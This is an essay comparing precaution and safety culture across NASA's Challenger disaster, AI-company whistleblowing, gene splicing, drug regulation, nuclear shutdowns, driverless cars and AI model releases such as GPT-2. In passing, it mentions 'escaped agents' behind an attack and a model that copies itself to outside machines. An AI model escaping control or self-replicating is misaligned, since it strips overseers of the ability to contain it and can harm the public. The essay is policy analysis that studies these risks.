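A million reports don't show how much safer flying became, because the number depends on people's willingness to report as well as on danger. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect "weak" signals and form hypotheses, and says it is not meant for whistleblowing. An engineer who thinks the company is hiding a danger needs protection from an employer, which is harder to provide than the protection from a regulator that a pilot needs after admitting a mistake. Pilots also have an unusually strong fear of the hazard because they are on the plane, while an engineer who tests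 an AI model is usually in no more danger from it than anyone else.

### How repeated success wore down worry at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger launched at 36°F on January 28, 1986, and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at Thiokol overruled them under pressure from NASA.

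The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and then treated it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because it looked like deliberate misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls dropping that hypothesis after more than a year, when she discovered that actions the commission had called violations followed NASA's own rules.

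Vaughan found that the same sequence had repeated itself for years:

1. After a flight, engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings and treated it as a sign of danger.
2. They analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
3. The next shuttle flew and came back.
4. That success became a precedent for flying with similar damage, and later with worse.

She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Each step seemed reasonable to the people who took it, and the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments.

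The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12%. None of those flights had launched in such cold weather, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch at 36°F.

Frightening words had also stopped alarming people. In 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a "catastrophe" in a memo. NASA used that word for an official category of failure that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. Managers and engineers who wanted to express real alarm talked about having "a bad day".

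Pressure to launch shifted the burden of proof. The boosters' chief engineer told Vaughan that a redesign would take money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". The same standard applied in the argument on the night before the launch. Nobody had flown in such cold, so the engineers had too little data to prove that it was dangerous. The launch went ahead, although a requirement to prove that it was safe would have stopped it.

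In Vaughan's account, the pressure to keep to a schedule changed what everyone regarded as normal. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea. She does not think that managers knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule. NASA had already postponed Challenger three times, and the engineers who opposed this launch had won a two-month delay to an earlier one.

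The commission and Vaughan also differ on what people knew. The Presidential Commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know the O-rings' recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and would probably have waited if they had. Vaughan emphasises that many people below them knew about the damage and had stopped seeing it as a threat. Both can be true, because by her account risk reviews began with day-long arguments but shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top, and lost the doubts along the way. Boisjoly disliked her explanation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, since he had tried to stop the launch and others had chosen not to listen.

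Setting a release threshold in advance should make this kind of drift harder, but an AI company's threshold could still fail if the team that wants to release a model can also approve exceptions. NASA had a similar safeguard. After severe O-ring damage in 1985, managers placed a formal "launch constraint" on the boosters, which required an extra review before each flight. The project manager then waived it for every remaining flight before Challenger.

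Challenger is a single case, and Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster. Many organisations probably live with recurring faults for years without an accident, and those cases are rarely studied. But the pattern did recur at NASA. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry as a result. Vaughan was asked to join the investigation, and its findings were similar to those about Challenger.

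### What is known about AI companies

Much less evidence comes from inside AI companies, and most of it is from former employees, campaigners and the companies' own policies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the letter's two main complaints: confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from voicing their concerns, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute.

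California already protected employees who reported a breach of the law to the government or inside their company (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, 2025). The state's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects certain employees of advanced AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. That answers one of the letter's complaints, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final law applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer on another team who finds a problem, may have to rely on the older, narrower protection.

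Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that a programme works better if it offers financial rewards, anonymity and advice as well as legal protection. They studied only people who came forward, so the study provides less evidence about what keeps others silent.

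AI companies' written promises to staff who raise concerns vary. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public whistleblowing policy, xAI said it had a private one, and the Chinese company Zhipu declined to answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for its commitments to a speak-up culture, such as anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation. That score measures promises, so a hospital with punitive units like those Edmondson studied could also have earned it. Campaigners who interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* found that many did not know, understand or trust the internal channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identified one reason for distrust at OpenAI, which routes reports through the legal team that would also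 defend the company.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported more widespread silence in an October 2026 survey, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept a concern about safety, capability or accuracy to themselves in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing shares. Movchan, a commercial agency, ran the survey, and the figures may not describe the few companies that build the most powerful models. The whistleblower group AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at six of those companies. To keep out impostors without asking for names, it includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer.

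In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the summer's attack, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). In aviation, people who promptly report their own mistakes can be protected from punishment.

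Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right, and Koch campaigns for whistleblowers. But if other employees think Korbak lost his job for talking to outside testers, they will probably tell testers less, even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire him. The three researchers said they feared this was already happening.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety, and that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents before the attack. Vaughan's work is a reason to treat such allegations with care until the full record is available. The Challenger commission called as witnesses the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch but none of the eight others on the call, which made the dispute look like a simple one between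 good engineers and bad managers.

Some researchers want AI developers to copy high-reliability organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning preoccupation with failure into rules for safety research, including detailed documentation, attempts to break one's own results and several layers of checks. The proposal rests on an analogy with other industries. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that "culture is not an operating system" that a company can install with predictable effects, and Edmondson's findings from hospital units support that warning. An AI company could adopt aviation's reporting rules quickly, but its engineers might wait to see how managers treated the first people who used them.

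## Records from gene splicing, drugs, nuclear power and driverless cars

People have argued for decades about how caution affected gene splicing, drugs, nuclear power and driverless cars, and what people lost by waiting for them. Workplace studies can't show these effects, but researchers have estimated them carefully in some cases. Every estimate compares what happened with a guess about what would have happened under different rules, so it depends as much on the guess as on the data.

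### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford worked with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. The laboratory planned to put this DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces both the fear and the excitement about gene splicing to two of Berg's graduate students, Janet Mertz and John Morrow, who did some of these experiments and abandoned others.

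In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That July they published an open letter in *Science* asking researchers to pause until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

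About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They replaced the pause with rules that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, and the most dangerous needed sealed rooms with filtered air. The scientists also wanted a second barrier, *biological containment*, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out some experiments, including those with genes for toxins. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

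An AI sandbox is like the sealed room. AI testers rarely have the second barrier, because they can't learn what the full model can do by testing a weakened one.

The feared epidemic never came, either because the containment worked or because there was little to contain. An NIH experiment in the late 1970s gave better evidence. Researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Results like this helped persuade the NIH to relax its guidelines from 1978 onwards. They suggest that the original fear was too great, although the researchers worked in a maximum-containment laboratory because nobody knew beforehand what would happen.

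The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nearly two years passed between the letter and the guidelines. Genentech had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982. Even if caution delayed that approval by the full two years, most diabetics lost little, because they already had insulin from pigs and cattle. Children treated for poor growth may have lost more. Their growth hormone came from human corpses, and some batches carried a fatal brain disease. A gene-spliced version replaced it in 1985. If that version could have arrived in 1983, some children would have avoided two years of exposure.

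People who admire Asilomar think the pause earned the scientists the freedom to regulate themselves. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, credits self-policing with avoiding both a patchwork of local laws and a rigid federal one. Local restrictions were a real possibility, since the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some gene-splicing work at Harvard and MIT in 1976. If Congress had written the 1976 rules into law, they would probably have been much harder to relax two years later. Critics reply that the scientists created the alarm themselves. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it.

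Both sides can be right. The danger was smaller than the scientists feared, but two years of caution may still have been less harmful than a decade of restrictive law. Nobody can check the second claim, because Congress never passed such a law.

### Thalidomide and the law that followed

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and roughly 10,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries, most of them in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up the application to sell it for more than a year by asking for better safety data. Her delay prevented much harm, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it.

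The thalidomide scandal pushed Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Kelsey had been able to block thalidomide because the FDA could already keep unsafe drugs off the market. The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug works before selling it. Because the scandal was about safety rather than effectiveness, it is weak evidence for this requirement, which is the part of the law that critics attack.

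The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to weigh that law's costs against its benefits. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that drug innovation fell sharply. On his figures, American companies introduced an average of about 42 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He then put a money value on both sides:

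- The benefit was the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work.
- The cost was the lost *consumer surplus* on effective drugs that never appeared, meaning the amount by which their value to buyers would have exceeded their price.

The cost was much larger. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on everything Americans spent on drugs.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the law caused the fall. Peltzman's own figures show that the number of new combinations of existing drugs was already falling before the law passed, from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62. Thalidomide may also have made companies and doctors more careful even without the law. Economists who later compared America with Britain found that new drugs became scarcer in both countries but that the fall was steeper in America, which suggests that the law was partly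 to blame.

Valuing drugs by what buyers would pay is also questionable, because supporters of the law argued that patients and doctors could not tell which drugs worked. Peltzman partly dealt with this by checking his results against expert ratings of drugs. In a friendly early review, the magazine Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject the idea of letting patients judge whether drugs work, and would not produce a rival calculation.

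*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a later critique of the FDA, compares the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" ones, where doctors prescribe a drug for a condition the FDA has not approved it to treat. Neither comparison relies on a single date. But drugs used off-label have already passed safety tests, so their success is weak evidence for selling drugs that have passed none.

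According to an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the cost of developing a drug rose to about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times what it was in the early 1960s. Development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, as chemists moved on to harder diseases.

### Counting lives on both sides

Peltzman measured effects in money, and most of the costs he counted came from drugs that companies never developed. The effect of reviewing finished drugs faster is easier to measure. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which shortened the wait for a decision. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs approved in this period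 and later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years of life. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest harm, patients gained about 84,000 years.

This result supports faster review rather than less testing. The companies had already finished their trials, and the FDA mainly needed more people to read the results. An AI company whose evaluators are waiting for computer access or staff could likewise save time without dropping a test.

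*Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Pfizer's main trial still had over 40,000 participants. Companies saved time by overlapping stages that they normally run one after another, and by making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This was expensive, because the doses would have been useless if a vaccine had failed, but it did not expose patients to an untested product. So how much testing delays a product depends partly on how much people are willing to pay.

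*Peltzman Revisited* also finds that after a 2017 law made it easier to sell generic drugs, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Easier copying discouraged companies from inventing new drugs, but the gain to patients outweighed that loss.

### Why victims of delay are hard to see

Suppose a regulator approves a drug that kills 100 people. Their families know what happened, lawyers can name the drug, and a committee can ask who signed the approval. Suppose instead that the regulator spends an extra year reviewing a drug that would have saved 1,000 people. Those people die of heart disease or cancer, and their death certificates list only the disease. Nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved, so no family has a complaint.

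Kelsey deserved her medal, but regulators get no similar recognition for approving a good drug six months early. A regulator who fears blame will therefore demand more testing than one who only wants to save lives.

Victims of delay become visible when they know a treatment exists and have time to organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon made access faster for patients with life-threatening illnesses. People who would benefit from a drug that nobody has invented can't campaign for it.

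An AI company may have the opposite bias. A late launch shows up in quarterly revenue, and the managers who must approve another month of tests feel it directly. A faulty model may harm strangers, and investigators may never trace the harm to the company. Peltzman's argument about the FDA therefore gives little reason to think that AI companies test too much on their own, though it would apply to a government agency that could block models.

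### Germany after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and set a deadline of 2022 for closing the rest. Its reactor safety commission, which examined the plants at the government's request, reported that they were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, but this didn't change the decision.

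Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then compared this with what actually ran. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The first version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on an economics blog, quotes that version's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of almost $8 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total.

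The version Jarvis and colleagues later published in an economics journal gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still conclude that policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

A rough calculation supports them. If a major accident would kill 10,000 people, the closures would have to remove an 11% chance of one every year to save as many lives as the extra pollution took. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors have about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, around a hundredth of the 11% needed. Avoiding financial losses doesn't justify the policy either, since a 0.1% annual chance of losing €500 billion is an expected loss of €0.5 billion a year.

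Two things weaken the estimate. Nobody can identify the 1,100 people, because researchers infer such deaths from the statistical link between pollution and mortality. The estimate also depends on when the reactors would otherwise have closed. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so some of them would have closed soon under the older plan. Fear after Fukushima is responsible for the years between their actual closure and the date planned under the 2002 law, and earlier politics for the years after that.

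### Japan after Fukushima

Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident and burned more fossil fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, followed the effects through household electricity bills:

1. Replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels raised the price of electricity.
2. People used less of it.
3. In very cold weather, more people died.

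Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima nuclear accident killed more people than the accident did. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the Cato Institute's summary of the study, attributes an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and cites projections that radiation will eventually cause about 130. Deaths from higher prices probably passed that combined total within four years, if the estimate holds for the whole country and not just the places in the study.

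The comparison is striking, but it doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the accident had already happened. To judge the decision, we would need to compare the deaths from cold with the deaths that future accidents at the closed reactors might have caused, which the study does not estimate. The government could also have kept the reactors closed and paid part of people's heating bills. On the other hand, the shutdown may have caused deaths through smoke from the extra fossil fuel, which the study leaves out because it covers only the effect of prices.

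About nine tenths of the deaths from the accident itself came from the evacuation, which was a precaution. Many of the dead were old or ill people whom officials had rushed out of hospitals and care homes. Some evacuation was sensible, because leaving everyone in place would have exposed them to more radiation, but moving the frailest patients more slowly might have saved many of them. Sunstein's complaint that precautions create their own risks fits this case unusually well.

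### The argument for imperfect driverless cars

Driverless cars are the simplest case because human-driven cars are so dangerous. Crashes involving human drivers killed more than 37,000 people in the United States in 2016. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, each year without them leads to more deaths.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, modelled this in a 2017 report called *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

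| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Time until driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars also become 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them in the short run too.

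Much of RAND's result depends on its assumption that driverless cars improve by driving on the road, so a rule that keeps them off the road also keeps them from getting better. If they could learn nearly as much from simulation or from driving with a human supervisor, waiting would do less harm. RAND writes in the full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, that large improvements "may be difficult prior to deployment".

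The model covers a 20-year delay, but it can also be used to estimate the effect of a shorter one. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would prevent 72% of road deaths, or about 27,000 a year at the 2016 level. A pause that set the whole development path back by a month would eventually lead to a twelfth as many additional deaths, about 2,200. Few pauses have that effect, because when one company stops, its rivals carry on, and engineers use the time to fix faults.

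RAND's model doesn't support releasing a driverless car that is worse than a human driver. Kalra thinks the right point for release is somewhere between slightly better and nearly perfect, because a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. She adds that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached either standard. Kalra's husband ran a robotics company that makes driverless vehicles, although RAND says this didn't influence the report.

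### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered them. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer avoid it, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

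That left the human operator, who was looking at her phone. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. Managers rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. The division had over 1,000 employees and no safety manager.

In Uber's case, the test itself killed someone. A public road gives realistic conditions that a closed track can't, but testing there puts everyone on the road at risk. Uber relied on its operators instead of a sandbox to protect the public, and it had weakened that protection to gather data faster.

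Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It restored the second operator, left Volvo's automatic braking on, and changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When it resumed, it kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. Uber made these changes in response to that crash, so the simulation doesn't show how the car would have handled a different one. But the changes were ordinary, and Uber could have made most of them before the fatal crash.

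On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company's written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and Cruise didn't correct the report even after giving the regulator a video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000.

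California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly for misrepresenting safety information, according to CBS News. General Motors stopped funding the company in December 2024. In ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so its decision doesn't clearly show the backlash that Kalra predicted. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of under $500 million, according to Michigan Public (2024). The crash and the false report made a weak business worse, but they did not stop the industry, since Waymo kept expanding.

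### Waymo's record and its limits

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the distance driven. They also had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

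Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, but they use crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo adjusts for the districts where its cars drive and for minor crashes that people never report to the police, but it can't adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, careful person would do better than that average. None of this seems likely to explain the whole 82% gap.

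The record is too short to compare deaths. About 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the same distance. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. AI testers face the same problem when engineers retrain a model after testing it.

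The figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying paying passengers in California only in November 2025. In May 2026 its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, so Waymo paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5 three cars drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Six days later California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, affecting five of its 13 service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

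Waymo's good record on city streets is consistent with California's freeway ban, because the 271 million miles contain almost no information about how the cars behave at a freeway construction site. The ban did not affect the well-tested part of the service, and Waymo kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Passengers lost some time on longer trips. A few may have been in more danger if they drove themselves on the freeway instead, but nobody has measured Waymo's freeway crash rate well enough to tell.

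### What separates the cases

| Case | Could someone stop the harm once it began? | Could tests detect the danger? | Did the restrictions loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Probably not, if an altered microbe had spread | Yes, in animals | Yes, from 1978 |
| Drugs | Yes, by withdrawing the drug, but the injuries remain | Yes for common side effects, poorly for rare ones | Review became faster, but proof of effectiveness is still compulsory |
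| Nuclear power | Only with difficulty, and land can stay contaminated for decades | Only in part, because major accidents are so rare | No in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023; yes in Japan, which began restarting them in 2015 |
| Driverless cars | Yes, a company can recall its fleet within a day | Yes for injuries, not yet for deaths | Yes, with new limits when faults appear |

Deaths are irreversible in all of these cases, but the cases differ in how many more people would be hurt before someone could stop the harm. A spreading microbe might have hurt people without limit, so it made sense to pause before the first experiment, and even Wildavsky accepted precaution against errors of that kind. With cars, a small fleet and a quick recall keep the number low, so the case for learning on the road is much stronger. A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers is closer to the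 cars, while a model that anyone can download, or that copies itself to outside machines, is closer to the microbe.

Fear led to useful tests when the people who were afraid could run them. The biologists who worried about gene splicing knew how to feed bacteria to mice, and within a few years they had a result that reassured them. German voters who feared a meltdown could not run a similar experiment. They could keep the reactors or close them, and closing them produced no new evidence about whether the fear was justified.

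How long a restriction lasts may matter more than how strict it is at the start. Berg's moratorium was severe but held up research for seven months. The 1962 drug law has applied to every new medicine for more than 60 years, so even a modest cost per drug adds up to a large total. California's order to Waymo has no fixed end date and lasts until the company shows regulators that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

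## AI release decisions made out of caution, from GPT-2 to Mythos

AI companies have been holding models back out of caution for only a few years, whereas drugs and reactors have decades of records. In the best-known early case, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but declined to release the full version.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in a fitting style, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news stories, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam or *phishing* (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The full model had 1.5 billion *parameters* (numbers adjusted during training),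 but OpenAI published only a version with 124 million.

The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks. In May it switched to a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

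Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, four outside institutions studied the model. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed what it wrote. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. By November readers had scored the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small increase from the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A staged release is useful for this kind of measurement because each stage helps show how much danger the next one would add.

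Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, though they did not find anyone doing it. OpenAI's own software for spotting GPT-2's text was about 95% accurate, but when few articles are machine-written, most of those flagged by such a detector can be human-written. Suppose 1% of articles are machine-written and a detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it will flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

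The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not see every threat. That is weak evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have. Events in the years after its release are better evidence.

Clark (2024), who co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement while working at OpenAI, looked back at the decision five years later in *Import AI 375*. He found that every misuse listed in the announcement had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and with less damage than he had expected. Filling the internet with low-grade text to make money was the most disruptive use, and nobody had listed it. He also thinks OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, but misuse spread only once simple chat interfaces let anyone use the technology.

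OpenAI anticipated the kind of harm but misjudged its timing and size. If GPT-2 did little damage after its full release in November 2019, withholding it until then probably prevented little harm. The delay may still have helped people prepare for later models, but the detectors developed during it were not accurate enough to use alone.

### The charge of hype

Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's 2019 announcement about GPT-2 as a publicity stunt and a breach of scientific openness, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, even if they doubted that this model was very risky. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. The EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without backing it up.

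Clark later agreed with the critics on that last point. OpenAI had run an experiment on fake news articles but none on impersonation, so outsiders had no good way to check its reasoning. Publishing a test for each danger it named would have made the company harder to accuse of hype, whatever its motives. The same suspicion arose over Mythos in 2026, when the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's programme for defenders "a fantastic PR move".

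Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 also led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated the model. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also adopted staged releases. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher who had planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, decided not to after talking to the company and others.

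Withholding GPT-2 could not have kept the technology scarce for long. Clark estimates that training it cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024. When costs fall that quickly, withholding a model only delays others from building it, so a great deal depends on what people do in the meantime.

Users lost little while OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, because they had the smaller versions throughout. By July 2019 a company had built a tool on GPT-2 that completed programmers' code. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, lists help with prose, poetry and programming among the benefits, but a model that became incoherent after a few paragraphs could give little help with any of these.

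In 2024 Clark drew the lesson that strict rules should not be based on confident forecasts, since governments rarely give back powers they have taken. That is in some tension with his later call for appropriate fear, but both times he wanted more measurement of what AI systems can do, which GPT-2's critics had also found missing.

### From six months of testing to days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days with its new models. The newspaper spoke to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless" and thought companies should be growing more cautious. Insiders attributed the change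 to pressure to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

These testers feared the hazard but did not get more time. The people who set the schedule were apparently more worried about rivals. Fear of a hazard can lead to testing only if someone who can change the release date shares it.

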